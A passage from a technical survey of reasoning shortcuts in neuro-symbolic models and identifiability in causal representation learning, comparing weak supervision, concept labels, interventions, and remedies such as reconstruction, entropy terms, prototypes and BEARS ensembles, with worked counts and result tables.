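In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) require less information about each pair, giving the learner the number of factors that changed but not which ones. If the factors are continuous and independent, and the set of unchanged factors varies enough from pair to pair, the data determine the factors up to ICA equivalence. Two nearby video frames of a robot arm are a natural example of such a pair, since some joints will have moved and others not.

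Yes-or-no concepts have a simple counterpart to this result. With three concepts, the earlier square of two-bit combinations becomes a cube, where each edge joins two combinations that differ in one concept. If a one-to-one remapping always turns a change in one true concept into a change in one learned concept, it maps edges to edges, so it is a symmetry of the cube and falls within ICA equivalence. Without the one-to-one requirement, pairs that differ in one concept may not rule out any remappings. Under two-bit XOR, for example, all 16 remappings that fit the labels already turn a change in one true concept into a change in one learned concept.

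Discreteness also complicates data collection, because a yes-or-no concept may well keep its old value when it is redrawn, while a continuous factor almost certainly takes a new one. The number of concepts that change therefore varies from pair to pair. Locatello and colleagues' practical method estimates this number for each pair instead of assuming it, though without a general guarantee.

### When one change causes another

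In real data, changing one concept often changes others. If a pedestrian presses a button that turns the light red, footage from before and after differs in both "pedestrian" and "red light". A learner that assumed only "pedestrian" had changed would wrongly attribute the change in the light to that concept.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer et al., 2022) solves this problem for continuous factors. The learner sees pairs showing a scene before and after a perfect intervention on at most one factor, with the noise of the other factors unchanged. It doesn't know which factor was the target, but every factor must be the target in some pairs.

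In the scene with the lamp, brightness is z₂ = z₁ + e₂, where z₁ is position and e₂ is surplus brightness. A disc at position 1 with a surplus of 0.5 has a brightness of 1.5. Moving it to position 3 raises its brightness to 3.5, so both factors change, but the surplus stays at 0.5. If an experimenter instead sets the brightness to 0, the position stays at 1 and the surplus, calculated with the original formula, becomes −1. In both cases, only the target's noise value changes, which lets the learner sort the pairs by target.

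The independence that a perfect intervention creates then distinguishes brightness from surplus brightness, as it does with unpaired data. Brehmer and colleagues prove that the pairs determine the causal graph and determine the factors up to ICA equivalence.

This last step can fail for yes-or-no concepts. Suppose red lights and pedestrians don't influence each other, and in each intervention on pedestrians, a fair coin toss determines whether the new scene has one. A rival model replaces "pedestrian" with "a red light or a pedestrian, but not both" and adds an arrow from the red light to this new concept. After an intervention on pedestrians, the new concept is also a fair coin toss, whether or not the light is red. When the light changes, the added arrow explains why the new concept changes too. The rival therefore fits all the pairs. A biased coin would exclude it. Knowing that some pairs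 differ only in the red light would also exclude it, because the new concept changes in those pairs too.

Pairs with unchanged noise are also hard to collect, and the earlier theorems about interventions don't require them. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark for causal representation learning, does provide images from before and after actions that may affect more than one factor. Some of the images come from photorealistic simulations and others from real-world observations.

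### Concept labels

Concept labels are the most direct kind of help. If someone labels all the concepts in an image whose true combination is g, the remapping must satisfy α(g) = g. Marconato and colleagues (2023) express concept supervision as a list of such conditions, each fixing some or all of the remapping's coordinates at one point. They note in their overview that, in the worst case, an unrestricted extractor needs labels for every combination, because it can fit the labeled ones and misread the rest.

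Rules reduce the number of labels needed, but the choice of images to label also matters. Under AND, labelling an image of 11 rules out no remappings, since no other combination gives label 1. Labelling an image of 01 cuts the number of remappings from 27 to 9.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* studies how many labels a task needs. In its opening example, a model must assign the digits 0 to 3 to four kinds of image, and the rules require the first and fourth to add up to 3, as well as the second and third. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy these rules. Labelling the second image as 1 leaves two of them, although the paper reports four, which is the count when several images may share a digit. Labelling the first image as well leaves only one. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternative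 assignments, but in the worst case every image whose interpretation is in doubt needs a label.

If the extractor reads each digit separately, a label for a digit in one pair applies to that digit in every other pair. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to choose among the nine pairs of non-zero digits that add up to 10. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports large gains from one labelled example per concept. Such methods rely on new images of a concept resembling the labelled one.

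Annotating one concept in every image doesn't necessarily determine the others. Shu and colleagues prove more generally that labels for a factor guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness. Under AND, even if the first bit is always labelled, the extractor can still read the second bit as either 0 or 1 whenever the first is 0. A task whose label is a single concept provides the same information as these annotations, so the ambulance's emergency rule already labels pedestrians.

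### What each source costs

The table shows how many remappings remain in the two-bit tasks when the extractor is otherwise unrestricted. The pairs cover every change of a single concept, and exactly one learned concept must change in each pair. If it is known which concept changed, the learned concept that changes must be the same one.

| Extra data | XOR | AND | XOR and AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 27 | 4 |
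| Pairs, changed concept unknown | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Both concepts labelled in an image of 01 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| First concept labelled in every image | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Pairs, changed concept known | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Known pairs are the closest substitute for interventions with known targets because they do the most to stop the extractor from mixing concepts. They can still leave a concept's values reversed, as under XOR. Labels fix names and values directly where they are available, and asymmetric rules also provide names. A second task helps when its rule distinguishes combinations that the first rule does not.

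Pairs can be easier to collect than labels. For example, Shu and colleagues point out that it is easier to find photographs of different people in the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. But Locatello and colleagues note that knowing exactly what two images have in common may itself require human annotation or a controlled setup. Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that foundation models could make concept labels easier to obtain, at the risk of adding errors.

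In the worst case, learning from pairs requires no less data than learning from labels. With 21 yes-or-no concepts that vary freely, there are 22 million possible changes of a single concept, over ten times the number of combinations to label. The derivation doesn't require all of these changes, but the number required still grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Pairs reduce the data needed only if the extractor can generalize from a few of them to scenes it hasn't seen.

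### Overriding a concept is a different kind of intervention

Concept bottleneck models predict named concepts and then compute the label from them. In research on these models, "intervention" instead means that a person overrides a predicted concept while using the model. If the model misses a pedestrian, the user sets "pedestrian" to true, and the inference layer recalculates the action. This changes a value inside the model, whereas an intervention in causal representation learning changes how the world produces the data.

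An override corrects one prediction but doesn't change the extractor, so the model will make the same mistake on the next similar scene. It also works reliably only if the concept names mean the same thing in the inference layer as they do to the user. For example, the earlier digit-addition model learned scrambled names, with "0" standing for 4. Given two images of 4, it labels both "0" and correctly answers 8. If a user changed the zeros to fours, the answer would be wrong, because the model's "4" stands for some other digit.

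If someone records the corrections and uses them to retrain the extractor, each one becomes an ordinary concept label.

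## Which methods from representation learning reduce reasoning shortcuts in practice?

Adding a second task, paired inputs or concept labels requires new data, but researchers have also tried to remove shortcuts by changing only the training loss or the network, often with methods from representation learning. Most of these methods are designed to prevent collapse, but an extractor can keep concepts distinct and still misread nearly all of them. Counts and derivations without a named source are worked out here.

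### Separate extractors

The most effective change so far has been to process each object separately. This removed the shortcuts from digit addition, and Marconato and colleagues (2023) found that it also did so for the parity of three bits, where the model received the true bits instead of images. Every near-optimal model learned a shortcut when one network processed the three bits together, but none did when the network processed each bit separately. Theory predicts this result when the same network processes every bit, since three independent networks could still reverse two of the bits without changing the parity.

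Like the sparsity conditions in nonlinear ICA, this method relies on each part of the input depending on only one object, so it can't separate concepts that belong to the same object. This problem arises in the Clevr scenes that Bortolotti and colleagues used, where a detector cuts out each object and one extractor then predicts its shape, colour, material and size from the same pixels. DeepProbLog with the true rules reached an F1 score of 0.99 on the labels but only 0.25 on the concepts.

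The rules explain part of this gap. They sort the scenes into three classes and mention only two of the eight colours, blue and yellow. An extractor of any design can therefore map the other six colours to one another in 6⁶ = 46,656 ways without changing any label.

### Reconstruction

A reconstruction loss adds a decoder, which has to rebuild the image x from the learned concepts c and some extra style variables z:

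R(x) = −E[log p(x | c, z)]

The average is over the concepts and styles that the extractor predicts for x. Nonlinear ICA relies on the same idea, since its learned factors must keep all the information in the observation. Marconato and colleagues prove that minimising this loss rules out collapse if the model keeps concepts and style separate, which reduces the number of possible remappings per label from M^M to M!. But if the style variables can also encode which digit is shown, the decoder doesn't need the concepts, and the guarantee no longer holds.

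On MNIST-EvenOdd, a dataset of even–even and odd–odd digit pairs, reconstruction rules out most reasoning shortcuts but not all. When both digits share a reader, 36 mappings from digits to readings fit the dataset's sums. Requiring the decoder to rebuild each digit from its own reading forces different digits to have different readings, which leaves only two mappings. One is correct, and the other swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, so it reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which has the same sum.

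Parity is a worse case. With the true rules and a shared reader, ruling out collapse cuts the number of remappings from 19,531,250 to 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800, but a reader drawn at random from either set would still get one digit in ten right on average.

In the 2023 experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction alone left concept F1 at 0.1 or less out of 100 for all three methods tested. Both the exchange and 24 of the excluded remappings would produce such a score, so the scores don't show whether reconstruction prevented collapse. Reconstruction also lowered label F1 for two of the methods, from 85.1 to 79.8 for DeepProbLog and from 98.1 to 76.3 for Logic Tensor Networks.

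### Entropy terms

An entropy term is a cheaper way to discourage collapse because it needs no decoder. For k concepts, Marconato and colleagues use

1 − (1/k) Σᵢ H(p(cᵢ))

where p(cᵢ) is the overall distribution of the model's predictions for concept i, and H is the entropy scaled to have a maximum of 1. The loss is zero only when the model uses all values of each concept equally often.

No identifiability theorem supports the entropy term, which can't distinguish between remappings that use the values equally often. If all training pairs in MNIST-EvenOdd are equally common, each digit appears as often as the digit it is exchanged with, so the term is the same for a model that reads every digit correctly and one that misreads them all. The table gives the concept F1 scores, out of 100, for each combination of remedies. Every model processed the two digits separately.

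| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

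In theory, reconstruction and one labelled digit should be enough, since a single correct label rules out the exchange. In practice, this combination failed for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but entropy and labels together worked well for both. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the Semantic Loss models improved less because they predict labels with a separate, flexible neural layer.

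The gains were smaller on BDD-OIA, the dataset of real driving scenes. The entropy term raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39.4 to 48.1, concept labels raised it to 60.5, and using both raised it to 61.7. With both, label F1 fell from 71.4 to 68.3. An entropy term is also a questionable fit for driving, where hazards are rare. If 2% of scenes contain a pedestrian, the term favours an extractor that predicts one in half of all scenes.

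### When the model also learns its rules

Bortolotti and colleagues tested models that learn the rules along with the concepts, which makes joint shortcuts possible. All the models process objects separately. The researchers matched each learned value to a true one before scoring, and measured collapse as the share of possible values that a model never predicts. Scores are averages over five runs.

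On digit addition, correct labels force every digit to have its own value, and the models that learned their rules scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on the concepts. The results for the parity of the sum were much worse:

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Collapse | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, true rules given | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | given |
| DeepProbLog variant, rules learned | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
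| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Self-explaining neural network | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| BEARS, an ensemble of extractors | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

A collapse of 0.80 and a concept score of 0.07 are exactly what a model would get if it distinguished only odd digits from even ones. Such a model uses two of the ten possible values, so its collapse is 0.80. Each of the two values is matched to one digit, but only a fifth of the images assigned that value show that digit, so the digit's F1 score is 1/3. The other eight digits score zero, so the average is 0.07.

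The self-explaining network uses a reconstruction loss and rules that can vary between inputs. It avoided collapse but scored only 0.49 on the concepts.

Removing the small entropy term from the concept bottleneck model lowered its concept score on addition from 0.99 to 0.74 and its rule score from 1.00 to 0.37, although its label score stayed at 0.98. Addition has no deterministic joint shortcuts, so the term helped training find a solution that perfect label predictions would have required anyway. On parity, where the labels allow many solutions, the concept score was 0.09 with the term and 0.08 without it.

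### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, such as cropped or blurred ones, and different outputs for different images. Two theorems describe what this training can recover when the hidden factors are continuous.

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that a loss of this kind recovers the "content", meaning the factors that the alterations leave unchanged. The content is recovered as a block separate from the style, but the factors within it may be mixed together. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) makes the stronger assumptions that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the factors of a copy scatter around those of the original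 in a specified way. The network then recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection. Both results rule out collapse, but the factors remain unnamed and some mixing is still possible.

Bortolotti and colleagues applied a contrastive loss to the predicted concepts of a concept bottleneck model trained on parity, using cropping, colour changes and blur. The loss consistently reduced collapse but didn't improve the concept score or the rule score. Reconstruction and entropy terms didn't improve these scores either, even when combined with the contrastive loss, while concept labels improved every measure. Contrastive learning had similar effects on Clevr. The reconstruction result may be partly due to a weak penalty, since its weight in the parity experiment was 0.01, below the paper's stated search range of 0.1 to 10. Bortolotti and colleagues had already concluded in their February 2025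 preprint that existing remedies often fail, even in combination.

Collapse fell, but the concepts did not improve. If the model had given each digit its own value, matching would have recovered the right names and the concept score would have been perfect. The model must therefore have used more values without tying each one to a single digit. The contrastive loss allows this. In a batch of N images, if a model uses K values equally often and treats copies alike, about N/K images share the same output and can't be told apart. Using ten values instead of two cuts this number by a factor of five, whether the values track digits or another feature that survives the alterations, such as handwriting slant. The collapse measure is also lenient, because it counts a value as used even if the model predicts it only once.

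A further experiment used the parity task whose training data leave out even–odd pairs, and tested a concept bottleneck model on those new combinations. Besides concept labels, the researchers could supervise the rules directly by giving the inference layer true concepts with their correct labels. The label scores were:

| Supervision | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
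| Rules | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels alone do not determine the rule for even–odd pairs, and rule supervision does not prevent the extractor from misidentifying the digits. Even with both types of supervision, the learned rules scored only 0.69 when given the true digits of the new pairs, and scores varied widely between runs.

### Prototypes

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues describe effective mitigation without significant annotation costs as an open problem. Prototypes keep that cost low by using a few labelled examples, or even just one, for each concept. A network turns every image into a vector, and the prototype c̄ⱼ for concept value j is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability that an image with vector v shows value j is proportional to

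exp(−‖v − c̄ⱼ‖²)

so images that look alike to the network get similar readings. *Right for the Right Reasons* combines this with the usual training on labels and rules. If a concept value has no labelled example, the method places its prototype at random near the average of the known ones, as long as at least two values of that concept have labels.

The paper's shortcut count assumes separability, which means that images with the same true value lie closest to the same prototype and images with different values lie closest to different ones. This assumption rules out collapse, so the labelled examples only have to match each group of images to its value. On MNIST-EvenOdd, separability would leave the same two remappings as reconstruction, and one labelled digit would show which is correct. But the trained network is not guaranteed to satisfy this assumption.

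With one labelled example per concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* tests the idea further with Soft-PNet, a method that keeps several combinations of concepts that fit the label for each training example. It weights them by how closely the images resemble the prototypes and trains the network towards the weighted average. For two images whose digits sum to 10, for example, (2, 8) gets a high weight if the images look like the labelled 2 and 8.

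Over ten runs on MNIST-EvenOdd, Soft-PNet classified 96% of digits correctly. The earlier prototype method, this time combined with the Semantic Loss, averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 17 points that the paper attributes to runs that learned shortcuts. Two versions of soft grounding without prototypes reached only 27%. On small Sudoku boards, where renaming the four digits in any of 4! = 24 ways leaves a valid board valid, Soft-PNet classified 99% of digits correctly, compared with at most 32% without prototypes.

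These comparisons are good evidence that labelled examples help, but an ablation on the Sudoku boards makes it less clear why. The paper calls removing the prototypes the most damaging change, but its table shows lower digit accuracy when the model kept only one candidate combination (73%) than when it had no prototypes (90%). The 90% is surprisingly high given the results for soft grounding, so the model without prototypes probably still learned from the labelled examples through another part of the loss.

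### Adding knowledge

Some recent methods target the same failures by changing how the model uses its rules. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) link each network output to one logical statement and report far fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods. One of their tasks is MNIST-Half, whose training pairs are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. With digits limited to 0 to 4, addition allows three remappings, including the correct one. But their rules for this task also require the digits to be 2 and 3 whenever the sum is 5, and 2 and 4 whenever it is 6, which only the correct remapping satisfies. On this task, the rules are therefore equivalent to concept labels and would remove the ambiguity under any architecture that enforced them.

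*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) adds expert rules as preferences, using a loss that gives less weight to combinations of concepts that break them. As Song and Hoehndorf point out, the penalty cancels once the extractor is certain of a combination that gives the correct label. Every deterministic shortcut therefore remains optimal, and the preferences can only influence which solution training reaches.

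This influence can still be useful. On digit addition, their method scored 0.50 on the concepts, while the other methods trained without concept labels scored at most 0.27. Most of the gain came from a preference about the order of the two digits, which can't be determined from their sum. Without it, the score fell to 0.26. On a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts, the method scored 0.36, compared with 0.33 for the best alternatives and 0.46 with full concept labels. A BEARS ensemble of three extractors scored only 0.29, but its confidence matched its accuracy much better. Users can therefore use such an ensemble to identify doubtful concepts, even when it doesn't correct them.

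### Sparsity

Other methods have identifiability theorems, but the experiments above did not test them on shortcuts. One is mechanism sparsity, which favors models where each hidden factor depends on few earlier factors or actions. Bortolotti and colleagues also cite a theorem by Goyal and colleagues that a type of concept bottleneck model can recover the intended concepts with label supervision and a sparsity penalty.

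Bortolotti and colleagues left the usual sparsity term out of their self-explaining network because they thought it would conflict with concept quality. They also suspect that a sparsity penalty would increase collapse in the concept bottleneck model on BDD-OIA. That model used nearly all of its concept combinations but scored only 0.43 on the concepts.

In the driving task, a sparsity penalty could either encourage or discourage reasoning shortcuts. If the extractor reports every hazard as a red light, the stopping rule needs one concept instead of two, so the penalty favours this collapse. The collapsed extractor cannot fit the labels once the ambulance's emergency task is added, because in an emergency the ambulance must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights. The penalty could then favour the correct concepts, since the emergency rule needs only "pedestrian" with them but might need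 both concepts if the extractor mixed the two hazards. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem on sparse predictors also relies on having many different tasks.

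## What can causal representation learning take from neuro-symbolic theory?

Neuro-symbolic researchers face finitely many deterministic wrong answers. They can search for these before training, and they can build models that spread their belief over the ones the labels don't exclude. Both ideas are harder to apply to continuous factors, but some hidden-factor models use discrete factors too. (Counts and examples without a named source are worked out here.)

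### Checking a task before training

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of tasks prone to shortcuts, and countrss, the counting tool described earlier. The tool's logical formula represents each remapping as a table of zeros and ones showing which true value goes to which learned value. A solver counts the formula's solutions exactly for small tasks, and ApproxMC estimates the count for larger ones. Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview that this estimate is within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability.

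The first three rows below give the published counts for three-bit rules. The last row follows from the counting formula for an unrestricted extractor.

| Training data and extractor | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One combination, with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One combination, with label 0 | 336 | 192 |
| All eight combinations, unrestricted extractor | 823,543 | 65,536 |

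The counts include the correct remapping. Those in the first three rows match a search over 384 candidates. There are 3! = 6 ways to pair learned bits with true ones, and each learned bit can copy its true bit, reverse it, always be 0 or always be 1, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384. With all the data, AND allows only the six reorderings, while XOR also allows reversing an even number of bits.

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that XOR is the more ambiguous rule, but the last row shows that this depends on the extractor. As noted earlier, the restricted search also misses learned factors that mix several true ones, which is a drawback for representation learning.

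### Searching for a single counterexample

Checking whether any wrong mapping fits is enough to certify a task. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino give the rules to a constraint solver, forbid the intended mapping, and have the solver search for another. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the type they study, which always give each kind of image the same label.

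Checking only whether two labels can be swapped can miss other relabelings that satisfy the rules. Suppose the correct labels for three kinds of image are 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say that the second label is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two labels breaks a rule, but adding one to every label gives 1, 2 and 0, which satisfies both rules.

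For one-to-one mappings, the paper proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single wrong mapping is a short, easily checked proof that a shortcut exists, but there is no known short proof of absence that works for every task. The paper's proof turns any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond exactly to the formula's solutions, so the task is free of shortcuts if and only if the formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is therefore #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula.

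These are worst-case results, but on eight rsbench tasks the solver took about half a second or less per task. However, it stopped after 10,000 mappings and used only two to eight synthetic examples for the four non-digit tasks. Using few examples can only overstate the number of shortcuts, so a result of zero would also hold for the full training set. For MNIST-EvenOdd, the solver found the same 35 shortcuts as the earlier algebra. It found one shortcut when different digits had to have different readings.

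The logarithmic bound on concept labels mentioned earlier has a simple form. If there are k wrong mappings and r possible labels, a learner needs at least

⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉

labels, because each answer divides the candidates into at most r groups. For MNIST-EvenOdd, the lower bound is ⌈log₁₀ 36⌉ = 2, and two labels are enough if one is for an even digit and the other for an odd digit.

An automatic repair method adds such labels one at a time. On BDD-OIA it added 21, one for each of the 21 concepts, so it did not reduce the number of labels needed. The paper also reports that repair did not succeed within 100 steps on SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of the same driving task. But each step fixes a new concept, so the method as described must finish within 21 steps, and the failure probably comes from the implementation.

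### The dispute over symmetries

The same paper explains shortcuts through symmetries, using a definition that applies one permutation of a shared set of values to every concept. Xu points out that four of the eight benchmarks don't fit this definition. In CLE4EVR, for example, the concepts are the colours, shapes, materials and sizes of two objects, and "red" and "cube" don't belong to a common set.

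One can force a fit by numbering the values of each attribute and permuting the numbers. Xu tried this on the rule that both objects must have the same colour, shape and material, which has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 solutions. The symmetries failed to connect 91% of the pairs of solutions. The only nontrivial symmetry swapped red with blue, rubber with metal, and cube with star, all at once, and left the toroid unchanged. Listing the shapes in a different order left a different shape unchanged, so the result depended partly on the order in the configuration file. When each concept had its own permutation instead, the symmetries connected all 12 solutions.

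The criticism doesn't affect the complexity results or the search for counterexamples, since neither uses the symmetry group, but it makes some published counts hard to interpret. The count of 5,759 one-to-one shortcuts for CLE4EVR is based on the assumption that eight concepts share eight values, whereas the benchmark has ten values of four different kinds. Xu could not reconstruct the encoding, but does not claim that the count is wrong under that encoding.

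### An audit for continuous factors

With continuous factors, one can sometimes count free parameters instead of remappings. Suppose the mixing is linear and the factors are independent Gaussians whose variances change from day to day. After rescaling, two factors can rotate into each other exactly when the ratio of their variances is the same every day. A group of m such factors leaves m(m − 1)/2 free angles. In the earlier example where only the disc's position varied more on the second day, brightness and size form a group of two, so one angle remains free. A third day on which only brightness varies more would remove it. This audit only requires comparing pairs of factors, so it is much easier than searching for shortcuts.

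With a nonlinear mixing function, the angle can depend on the disc's position, which leaves infinitely many free parameters. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf face a related problem in their framework, which counts each logical structure in inverse proportion to its number of symmetries. They describe extending this count to continuous spaces as the framework's central open problem.

One can still check a theorem's conditions. Lee and colleagues' condition on intervention targets, for example, requires comparing only 190 pairs for 20 factors, and an experimenter who chooses the targets can do this before collecting any data. Sufficient variability is harder to check in advance because it depends on how the hidden factors vary. If a sufficient condition fails, the factors may still be identifiable, whereas a wrong mapping found by a constraint solver is an actual shortcut.

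### Spreading belief over the alternatives

If removing the shortcuts takes too many resources, a model can at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) look for the extractor that fits the labels with the highest entropy over concepts. They prove that any extractor that fits perfectly behaves like a weighted mixture of deterministic remappings that also fit. An ensemble whose members have learned different shortcuts can therefore reach the maximum entropy. In the worst case, it needs as many members as there are such remappings, but in their experiments five to ten were enough for a large improvement.

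BEARS trains the members one after another. Each new member maximises

log-likelihood + γ₁ KL(its concepts ‖ ensemble average) + γ₂ H(its concepts)

where the first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards disagreement with the ensemble, and the third discourages overconfidence.

A single extractor often cannot spread probability in this way because most neuro-symbolic systems treat the concepts as independent given the image. Suppose "red light only" and "pedestrian only" should each get probability 1/2. Each hazard then has probability 1/2, so under independence the model gives probability 1/4 to neither being present and predicts "stop" with probability only 3/4. An ensemble avoids this because one member can put all its probability on "red light only" and another on "pedestrian only".

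*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) achieves the same within one model. The model starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps, each of which can depend on the concepts already filled in. If it has filled in that there is no red light, it can then predict the pedestrian with certainty.

On MNIST-Half, BEARS cut DeepProbLog's calibration error on concepts (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 69% to 37%, while an ordinary ensemble only cut it to 64%. On new digit pairs, BEARS cut the error from 87% to 38%. The calibration error on the training task's labels rose from 2% to 9%. Marconato and colleagues report that BEARS was correctly uncertain about every digit except 0. But once 0 is known, the training sum 0 + 1 = 1 also determines 1 for an extractor that reads each digit separately, so its uncertainty about 1 comes from rewarding disagreement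 rather than from real ambiguity.

The uncertainty also helps choose which concepts to label. In a task about coloured shapes, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries guided by BEARS. It levelled off at around 75% when the queries were random or followed DeepProbLog's own uncertainty.

### Why a uniform spread?

If several concept combinations explain a label equally well, maximum entropy gives them equal probability. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf add an argument from symmetry. If concept relabellings that leave every label unchanged can turn any of these combinations into any other, only the uniform distribution over the combinations stays the same under all these relabellings.

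They tested this on images of the digits 0 to 5, where one label covered 1 and 2 and another covered 3, 4 and 5. Averaging a single model's predictions over the known symmetries cut its calibration error on these five digits from 0.59 to 0.01. A diffusion model reached 0.02 after ten times as much training, and the best BEARS ensemble reached 0.10. The averaging method had an advantage because it was given the exact symmetry group, while the other two had to learn the ambiguity from the labels.

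Both arguments assume that only the labels distinguish the alternatives. If a designer knows that red lights are much more common than pedestrians in the road, the frequencies of the different kinds of scene are evidence about which concept is which, and a uniform spread over the alternatives does not use that evidence.

### Can hidden-factor models do the same?

Causal representation learning methods usually return one set of factors from the many that fit. Spreading probability over those sets would be of little use if they differed only in the order or scale of the factors, which someone can fix by inspection. It would be more useful if the factors remained mixed. With only soft interventions, for example, a model might recover the disc's brightness only up to an added multiple of its position.

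No probability distribution is uniform over all real multiples, so the model cannot spread probability evenly over them. It can either use a prior that makes some multiples more likely than others or report what is the same under all the alternatives. In this example that is the position, and in the driving task it is whether there is a hazard.

Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, use priors to compute a distribution over hidden structures instead of a single answer. Their factors are discrete, and each environment may come from soft interventions on several unknown factors. The distribution has many separate peaks, some of which differ only in the order of the factors, so they use a sampling method that tracks many candidate solutions at once. In the World Values Survey, with countries as environments, they found factors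 they interpreted as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism. They note that research on uncertainty in causal representation learning lags behind research on identifiability.

### When the hidden factors are discrete

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes the closest counterpart to concept learning, a model with yes-or-no hidden factors. The model's measurement graph records which factors directly affect each observed variable. This graph has the same form as the Q-matrix for test questions, but the observed variables can be continuous measurements or counts as well as yes-or-no answers.

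The theorem requires at least 2K + 1 observed variables for K factors. There must be two separate sets of K variables in which each factor can be matched to a different variable it affects. Each factor must also affect at least one of the remaining variables. A variable may depend on several factors, but no factor may affect every variable that another factor affects. With two factors, five measurements can be enough if one responds only to red lights, one only to pedestrians, and three to both.

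The proof reduces the ambiguity in stages:

| What the learner has used | Remaining relabellings | For K = 2 | For K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough separate measurements | (2^K)! | 24 | 40,320 |
| The measurement graph | 2^K · K! | 8 | 48 |
| Measurements rise when all their factors are present | K! | 2 | 6 |

After the second stage, the factors are identified up to ICA equivalence. The last stage rules out reversed values, so only the order of the factors remains unknown. For continuous factors, the scale usually remains arbitrary as well.

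Zhang and colleagues also assume that the measurements are independent once the factors are known, which is rarely true of neighbouring pixels. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this assumption for images. It lets continuous factors such as lighting vary smoothly while the concepts stay fixed. The images of each concept combination then form a connected set that doesn't overlap with any other, so it is possible to tell which images share a combination. To separate the individual concepts, the paper requires, like Zhang and colleagues, that no concept's observed variables be a subset of another's. This is plausible for a dog's eyes and ears in a portrait. But in street scenes, a pedestrian can appear almost anywhere, so the pixels that can show a traffic light may all be among those that can show a pedestrian.

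### What logical rules could add

Rules could help identify which recovered variable represents which concept, which these theorems leave open. Suppose a model has recovered "red light", "green light" and "pedestrian" up to order. The stopping rule, together with labelled scenes, reduces the six possible orders to two, because only the green light is irrelevant to stopping. The ambulance's emergency rule then distinguishes pedestrians from red lights, and neither step requires retraining the model.

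A label can also serve as another measurement. If every measurement that responds to red lights also responds to pedestrians, the condition on subsets fails. The stopping label doesn't help because it depends on both hazards, but a label that depends on red lights alone would. For Zhang and colleagues' theorem to apply, such a label would have to be slightly noisy, because the probabilities of a yes-or-no measurement can't be exactly 0 or 1.

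Both theorems require every combination of concepts to occur, so rules that forbid some combinations can cause problems. If red and green lights are never on together, they can be replaced with a single concept whose values are red, green and off. Zhang and colleagues extend their theorem to factors with several ordered values, but any order of red, green and off would be arbitrary.

Another remedy is to treat unlikely combinations as rare instead of impossible, as Song and Hoehndorf do with their soft preferences. In a hidden-factor model, knowing how common each concept is could also help assign names to the factors. For example, knowing that pedestrians are rarer than red lights would rule out the swap that remained in the earlier second-city example.

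## Do the guarantees hold with finite data and real systems?

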